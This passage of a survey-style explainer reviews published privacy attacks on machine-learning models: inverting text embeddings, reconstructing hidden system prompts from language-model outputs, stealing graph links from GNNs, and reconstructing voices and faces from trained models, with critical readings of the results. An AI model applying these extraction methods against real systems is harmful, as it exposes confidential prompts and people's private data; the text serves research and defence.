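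Reconstructed text can reveal private information even when its wording is rough. ZSinvert reconstructed an email congratulating someone on a promotion to managing director as broken English that included "congratulations", "promotion" and "MD". GPT-4 classified over 80% of reconstructed emails from the energy company Enron as leaking information. But it was asked whether the reconstruction leaked "any information", so a correct guess at the topic may have counted.

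Zhang and colleagues say that ZSinvert needs far fewer queries than Vec2Text, but this is true only when the attacker inverts a small number of texts. ZSinvert scores 900 candidates at each of 32 positions, which takes 28,800 queries per search, or about 290,000 per text for ten searches. Vec2Text needs about 10 million queries for training but at most a few thousand for each text, so it needs fewer in total after about 35 texts. The difference matters little if the attacker can download the embedding model and run it for free.

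*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes Zero2Text, a 2026 attack that combines the two approaches and needs no leaked texts. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker queries the victim's embedding model with some of them. The attacker uses each returned embedding to improve a linear map between their own embedding space and the victim's, and the map then helps to choose the next sentences.

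An attacker who can query embedding models still has to know which one to query. Raelijohn and colleagues show how to identify the model behind a search system that returns only an unordered set of documents. The attacker sends queries to the system, runs the same queries through each candidate model on a copy of the document collection, and rules out any model that returns a different set. Meaningless strings and odd instructions such as "Short answer only" can distinguish the models well. The method requires a public document collection and a list of candidates that includes the right model.

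### Embeddings without texts or queries

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, vec2vec, that needs neither leaked texts nor queries. The attacker has only a large collection of the victim's embeddings and an embedding model of their own. Vec2vec relies on the tendency of texts that are close together in one embedding model to be close together in another. It learns to translate embeddings between the two models, and is trained so that the translated embeddings resemble real ones as a group and translating an embedding there and back returns the original.

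The attacker can then treat the translated embedding as if it came from their own model, which they can query freely. The result is less precise than Vec2Text's output, but the translations preserve enough meaning to classify documents and infer some of their attributes.

The table lists what each attack needs. The GEIA and ALGEN figures are from the main tests, and the figures for queries per text are estimates based on the settings above.

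| Attack | Texts paired with embeddings | Queries per private text |
|---|---|---|
| GEIA | 133,000, from queries | None |
| Vec2Text | 5 million, from queries | Up to 3,200 |
| Huang and colleagues | 8,000, leaked | None |
| ALGEN | 1,000, leaked | None |
| ZSinvert | None | About 290,000 |
| vec2vec | None | None |

### Adding noise to embeddings

A company can add random noise to each embedding before storing it:

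φ_noisy(x) = φ(x) + λε

where ε is a vector of independent standard normal values and λ sets the amount of noise. Morris and colleagues measured the effect on Vec2Text and on search quality, using GTR and 32-token texts. NDCG@10 measures how well a search ranks relevant documents among its first ten results, and higher is better.

| Noise level λ | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Vec2Text's BLEU |
|---|---|---|
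| 0 | 0.302 | 80 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Noise at λ = 0.01 reduces the company's search quality by 2% and prevents the attacker from recovering most of the text. GTR's embeddings have length 1, and noise at this level has a length of about 0.01 × √768 = 0.28, so the stored embedding has a similarity of about 0.96 to the true one. In the example of the painter, a guess with the wrong birthday and birthplace already had a similarity of 0.99. The noise therefore hides the small differences that the corrector uses to fix such details.

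Adding noise to embeddings may protect them less well against other attacks. Morris and colleagues trained Vec2Text on embeddings without noise, and they acknowledge that training it with noise might help. Zhang and colleagues report that ZSinvert still works at a noise level of 0.01, and Chen and colleagues found that none of the defences they tried stopped ALGEN. Both attacks recover the gist of a text more than its exact wording, and embeddings must preserve the gist for search to work. Anyone who can query the embedding model can also embed "the patient has diabetes" and "the patient has asthma" and see which is closer to the stored embedding.

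*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports that zero-shot inversion recovered no meaningful words from an encoder that returns one noisy embedding for every four tokens. It attributes this to pooling the tokens, and calls the method a stronger defence than returning a single embedding for the whole text. But the encoder releases eight embeddings for a 32-token text instead of one, which would normally help an attacker. The noise may explain most of the result, or the attack may have been poorly suited to this format. An attack trained on the encoder's own output would be a better test.

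### Recovering hidden prompts

Text can also leak from a language model's output. Many apps put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. The system prompt may contain confidential rules or details about a customer. An attacker tries to recover the prompt from the model's output.

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (32,000 tokens for Llama 2). Most of these tokens never appear in the reply, but their probabilities still depend on the prompt. For example, a hidden prompt that mentions Lisbon might raise the probability of "Portugal" from one in a million to one in ten thousand, even if the model writes something else.

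*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a decoder trained to reconstruct a prompt from one full set of probabilities, much as GEIA reconstructs text from an embedding. Against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the decoder recovered 27% of prompts exactly, with a BLEU of 59. If a service does not return the full set but lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, an attacker can work out the missing probabilities through repeated queries.

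The probabilities for a single step may say little about parts of the prompt that affect only later words. PILS, an attack that Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore uses the probabilities from many steps. Feeding 32,000 numbers per step to a decoder would be unwieldy, but most of them are redundant. The model computes token i's score as wᵢ · h, where wᵢ is a fixed vector for that token and h is the model's internal state. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so for any reference token r,

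log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

In this version of Llama 2, h has 4,096 numbers. The differences for 4,096 suitably chosen tokens therefore determine h, which in turn determines all the other probabilities. The attacker can keep about an eighth of the probabilities without losing any information.

PILS exactly recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts as earlier attacks on the same test sets. On one test set, the exact recovery rate rose from 17% to 60%. An attack model trained on 16 generation steps also had a recovery rate 5 to 27 percentage points higher when the attacker gave it 32 steps.

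Most chatbots show only text, not probabilities. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) describes output2prompt, which works without probabilities by training a decoder on several replies to ordinary questions. An attacker can infer the purpose of the hidden instructions from a reply written in the style of a travel agent, but many differently worded prompts could produce that reply. The attacker is therefore more likely to recover what the prompt says than its exact words.

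Wen and colleagues also tested an attack, Complete, that they describe as recovering a prompt from a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on a set of texts, then gave it the first three words of one text and let it continue. For film-review sentences, BLEU fell from 61 after fine-tuning on 1,000 texts to 10 after fine-tuning on 20,000. For news stories, it fell from 41 to 26. The attack is closer to training-data extraction than to prompt recovery, because it requires GPT-2 to have memorised the text, whereas a hidden prompt is part of the model's current input.

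## Graphs, speech and vision-language models

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. In a social network, the nodes are people and the links are friendships. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies nodes using their attributes and links, for example to flag fake accounts. The attacker usually knows who the nodes are and wants to recover the links, so each piece of private data is a yes-or-no answer to whether two nodes are linked.

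### Stealing links from predictions

Each layer of a GNN updates a node's features by mixing in those of its neighbours. Two connected people therefore influence each other's features, and the network tends to give them similar predictions. He, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks*, base an attack on this. The attacker needs only the confidence scores f(u) and f(v) for two nodes, and computes

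d(u, v) = 1 − correlation(f(u), f(v))

Suppose the GNN sorts people into three interest groups and gives Ana the scores (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), Ben (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and Carl (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The correlation distance is 0.03 between Ana and Ben and 1.74 between Ana and Carl, so the attacker guesses that Ana knows Ben.

The attacker may also have any combination of three other things:

- the attributes of the nodes, with labels for a few of them
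- part of the private graph (half of its links, in the tests)
- another graph, on which the attacker trains a GNN to learn how similar the predictions for linked nodes tend to be

He and colleagues tested all eight combinations on three citation networks and five chemical datasets. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen linked pair ranks above a randomly chosen unlinked pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Where the attacker has another graph, the table reports the result for the graph that worked best.

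| Knowledge besides the predictions | Citeseer (citations) | AIDS (chemical) | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.959 | 0.691 | 0.816 |
| Another graph | 0.965 | 0.730 | 0.837 |
| Attributes | 0.878 | – | – |
| Part of the graph | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.944 |
| Part of the graph, another graph | 0.967 | 0.763 | 0.859 |
| Attributes, another graph | 0.969 | 0.875 | 0.922 |
| Attributes, part of the graph | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.970 |
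| All three | 0.977 | 0.925 | 0.935 |

He et al. give an exact figure for attributes on only one dataset, Citeseer. It is lower than the 0.959 reached with no extra knowledge. It presumably measures attributes without the predictions, because an attacker with both could ignore the attributes and match that score.

Part of the private graph helps the attacker most, because it provides real examples of linked nodes to train on, followed by attributes. Another graph adds little, and an unsuitable one makes the attack worse. Against Citeseer, an attacker who trained on Cora, another citation network, scored 0.965, but one who trained on the AIDS chemical data scored 0.801. Combining another graph with part of the private one also lowered the scores, because the attacker had to drop features that work only when both graphs have the same number of classes.

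### What the attacker could have guessed

As a baseline that did not use the GNN, He and colleagues predicted links from the known part of the graph, using measures such as the number of neighbours two nodes share. Most of their attacks beat this baseline. But on six of the eight datasets, comparing two nodes' attributes predicted links better than comparing the GNN's predictions for those nodes, so an attacker who already had the attributes might learn little from the model.

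The model can still reveal links that other information would not suggest. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) studies GNNs that can process new nodes, and reports that their predictions expose "surprising" links that ordinary link prediction misses. The basic attack also misses some links, those between nodes with dissimilar predictions. *LinkThief* (Zhang, 2024) addresses this with an attacker who has part of the private graph and another graph, and who learns what the surroundings of a link look like in both. *DM4Steal* (2024) instead trains a diffusion model on whatever the attacker knows to generate plausible links.

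High AUC scores also do not reflect how rare links are. Citeseer has 3,327 nodes and 4,732 links, so only about one in 1,170 possible pairs is linked, but He and colleagues tested equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. When they split the pairs into two groups by distance, the attack found 99% of the links, and 79% of the pairs it flagged were linked. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 27% of the unlinked pairs. Across the whole graph, it would flag roughly 1.5 million unlinked pairs and 4,700 linked ones. The attack is more dangerous when the attacker already suspects that two particular people know each other, or acts only on the closest matches. None of the eight datasets was a social network, so the tests did not measure how well the attack finds friendships.

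Returning only the two highest scores protects some datasets more than others. When the attacker had part of the graph, it lowered the attack's AUC from 0.961 to 0.855 on the AIDS dataset but only from 0.973 to 0.958 on Citeseer.

### Rebuilding a whole graph

GraphMI, a white-box attack from 2021, tries to recover all the links at once. *Model Inversion Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker has the GNN's parameters, every node's attributes and label, and an estimate of the number of links. The attacker looks for the links that would make the GNN predict the right labels.

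A link either exists or doesn't, so GraphMI gives each possible link a strength between 0 and 1, much as the canary attack on text classifiers mixes candidate words. If a holds all n strengths, the attacker solves

minimise over a in [0, 1]ⁿ: L_GNN(a) + αL_s(a) + β‖a‖

L_GNN is the GNN's prediction loss, L_s penalises links between nodes with different attributes, and the last term keeps the number of links small. After every gradient step, the attacker clips the link strengths to the range 0 to 1. The attacker then runs the result through the GNN and uses the similarity of the nodes' internal features to turn the strengths into probabilities. Finally, the attacker draws 20 graphs from these probabilities and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

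GraphMI recovered links with an AUC of 0.868 on Cora, 0.878 on Citeseer and 0.802 on AIDS. Comparing node attributes alone gave 0.803, 0.889 and 0.731, so using the GNN's parameters raised the AUC by about 0.07 on Cora and AIDS but not on Citeseer. Links that mattered more to the GNN's accuracy were easier to recover.

On Cora and Citeseer, GraphMI did worse than He and colleagues' simplest attack, which scored 0.929 and 0.959 using only predictions. The experiments differ in other ways, but there is good reason to expect this result, because those predictions came from running the GNN on the private graph, while GraphMI's attacker has only the trained weights. A server in split inference has the same advantage over someone who only downloads the model, since it receives values computed from the private data.

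Zhang and colleagues also describe a label-only version, RL-GraphMI. An agent adds one link at a time to a candidate graph, submits the graph to the GNN, and receives a reward if the share of correct labels does not fall.

MNEMON reconstructs a graph's links from a released set of node embeddings, without access to the model or its predictions. According to Zhou and colleagues, the attacker also needs no attributes, known links or separate graph. The attack learns a distance measure suited to the embeddings, then refines the links with a graph autoencoder. *Finding MNEMON* (2022) scores the reconstructed graph by how many of its links are real, which is a more demanding test than AUC on a balanced sample. With Cora embeddings from DeepWalk, which places nodes close together if short random walks often visit both, 57% of the reconstructed links were real and the attack found 63% of all real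 links. For GNN embeddings, the figures were 46% and 50%.

Most of MNEMON's accuracy comes from the embeddings' basic geometry. Just linking each node to its nearest neighbours gives an F1 score of about 0.51 on the DeepWalk embeddings, compared with MNEMON's 0.60.

### Voices from a speaker-recognition model

A speaker-recognition model has one class per person, like a face classifier, so a class representative could expose someone's voice. In *Introducing Model Inversion Attacks on Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2023), Pizzi, Boenisch and colleagues attacked SincNet, a network that identifies speakers from raw audio. The private data was recordings of 462 people. The attacker has white-box access and a speaker's identifier. They start from random noise and use gradients to change the sound wave until the model assigns it to that speaker.

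When the attacker inverted each 200-millisecond window of audio separately, the model assigned up to 55% of the results to the right speaker. Pizzi and colleagues raised this to 90% with a sliding version, in which the attacker inverts one window, moves forward by about 30 milliseconds and inverts the next. The attack has therefore already shaped most of the audio in each new window.

These percentages are based on the target model's own output, and they can be high even when the reconstructions are meaningless, as with the early pixel attack on faces. The inverted audio did not necessarily sound like speech. SincNet also computes a vector of voice features for each recording. The inverted audio's vectors were about 0.75 away from the speaker's real ones, compared with 0.19 between real recordings of the same person. The attack could open a voice lock that uses this model, but it did not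 recover intelligible speech.

Pizzi and colleagues also reconstructed the voice vectors directly, and the model assigned 100% of them to the right speaker. This test is easy to pass because only one layer separates the vector from the prediction. The reconstructed vectors were even further from the real ones (0.84), but they seemed to reveal whether the speaker was a man or a woman.

Finally, the researchers gave the inverted audio to a speech synthesiser that imitates a voice from a sample. They informally judged that a few of the results resembled the real speaker. The synthesiser produces a human voice from any input, so a few resemblances among 462 speakers could arise by chance. A listening test that included voices made from other people's samples would show whether they did.

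The attack used no generative prior. Starting from a real recording of someone else worked badly (23%), so an obvious next step would be to search the latent codes of a speech generator, as the successful attacks on faces do. The survey *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) cites no work on inverting audio models other than that of Pizzi and colleagues.

### Faces from models that answer questions

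A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer one token at a time. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, fine-tuned four of these models on private photographs. They paired each photograph with the question "Who is the person in the image?" and the person's name. The attacker has white-box access, the name and a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ. Their attack, SMI-AW, repeats these steps 70 times:

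1. Generate a face from the current latent code and give it to the model with the question.
2. For each token i of the name, compute the loss Lᵢ for predicting it from the face and the tokens before it.
3. Measure αᵢ, the attention the model pays to the image when it predicts that token, and compute the weight βᵢ = αᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼ.
4. Adjust the code to reduce Σᵢ βᵢLᵢ.

The weights matter because some tokens depend little on the picture. For example, a model that has already written "Candace Cameron" may predict "Bure" from the text alone, so the gradient for "Bure" would contain little information about her face.

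The weights helped only modestly. Over three runs on FaceScrub, they raised attack accuracy, as measured by the evaluation classifier, from 33.5% to 37.8%. Gemini's acceptance rate rose from 57.8% to 59.5%, which is within the variation between runs. The choice of loss had a much larger effect. Replacing cross-entropy with the logit loss from LOMMA raised Gemini's acceptance rate from 41% to 61%.

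The next table gives the share of FaceScrub reconstructions that each judge matched to the intended person.

| Target model | Evaluation classifier | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 38% | 61% | 57% |
| InternVL2.5 | 25% | 55% | 53% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 15% | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13% | 32% | 54% |

People accepted almost the same share of faces for every model, even though the other two judges found large differences. This suggests that many participants said "yes" to any plausible face. Showing them random faces from the same generator would measure how often this happens. The headline figure of 61%, for LLaVA on CelebA, is also a human rating and has the same problem.

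The CelebA experiment does answer another objection, that the models may have learned the names and faces of the actors in FaceScrub before fine-tuning. CelebA has no names, so Nguyen and colleagues invented them, and no model could have learned beforehand which name went with which face. Gemini still accepted 67% of the reconstructions, so the link between name and face must have come from the fine-tuning.

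Nguyen and colleagues also attacked the public versions of LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2, using the names of celebrities in the models' training data. They show pairs of similar-looking pictures but give no success rate.

### Images from their captions

CLIP uses an image encoder and a text encoder to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. *LeakyCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover a training image from its caption. The attacker needs white-box access and the exact caption used in training.

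The attacker first fine-tunes a copy of the image encoder so that tiny changes to a picture barely alter its embedding, which makes the gradients less noisy. Next, they use 2,000 other image–caption pairs to fit a matrix M that converts text embeddings into approximate image embeddings, much as ALGEN converts between two text models. If u is the caption's embedding, the attacker adjusts the pixels to solve

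minimise over x̂: 1 − cos(f(x̂), uM) + λTV(x̂)

where f is the fine-tuned encoder and TV is the usual smoothness penalty. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then sharpens the result without seeing the caption, and stops if the picture drifts too far from the reconstruction.

Chen and colleagues count a reconstruction as "highly similar" if it passes strict thresholds on four measures. On 5,000 images from LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images, 4.2% of reconstructions passed for one CLIP model and 0.8% for a larger one. None passed with an earlier inversion method. Chen and colleagues highlight a 258% improvement in structural similarity, but the score rose only from 0.04 to 0.15, so the typical reconstruction was still poor.

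Some of the detail may come from Stable Diffusion, which learned from similar web images. Without the sharpening step, 1.0% of reconstructions passed. As a control, the researchers gave Stable Diffusion the captions directly, and 0.4% of its pictures passed. CLIP therefore seems to have contributed something, but a better test would run the whole attack on images that CLIP had never seen.

The rate was 5.7% for photographs of faces. Chen and colleagues call these faces identifiable, but none of their four measures checks identity. They also did not repeat the Stable Diffusion control on faces.

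They also used the scores of poor reconstructions to predict whether a face had been in CLIP's training data, with an accuracy of 83% to 91%. This is membership inference, because computing the scores requires the original photograph. The faces from the training data all came from one collection, LFW, so the test may partly have detected differences between collections.

SMI-AW and LeakyCLIP both need white-box access. Anyone can get that access to LLaVA or CLIP because their developers publish the weights, but a company that fine-tunes a model on private photographs would usually keep the new weights on its own server.

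An attacker who has the embedding of a private image, not just its caption, should find the image easier to reconstruct. *TrustCLIP* (2026) reports that CLIP embeddings are easier to turn back into images than those from several other kinds of vision model, and proposes training CLIP against a diffusion-based attacker to prevent this.

### Specificity, priors and ways to check

These attacks start from very different amounts of information about the private data. Identifying one speaker out of 462 takes about 9 bits, and a name in a vision-language model's answer carries about the same amount, regardless of its length in tokens. A caption of 20 tokens can carry around 300 bits, enough to describe a particular scene. LeakyCLIP can therefore be used to try to reconstruct one photograph, while the attacks on names and speakers target a likeness. A GNN's predictions reflect each node's neighbours,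 so they can reveal a particular link.

The priors available for graphs also differ from those for images. A single face generator can serve as the prior for attacks on any face-recognition model, but the links in citation graphs are a poor guide to the bonds in molecular graphs.

An attacker who reconstructs a face or a voice can judge the result by looking or listening, although a good generator makes a wrong result convincing. In a reconstructed graph, a false link looks exactly like a true one. Researchers find graphs easier to check, because they can compare every link with the real graph but need human judges to decide whether a face or voice is the right one.
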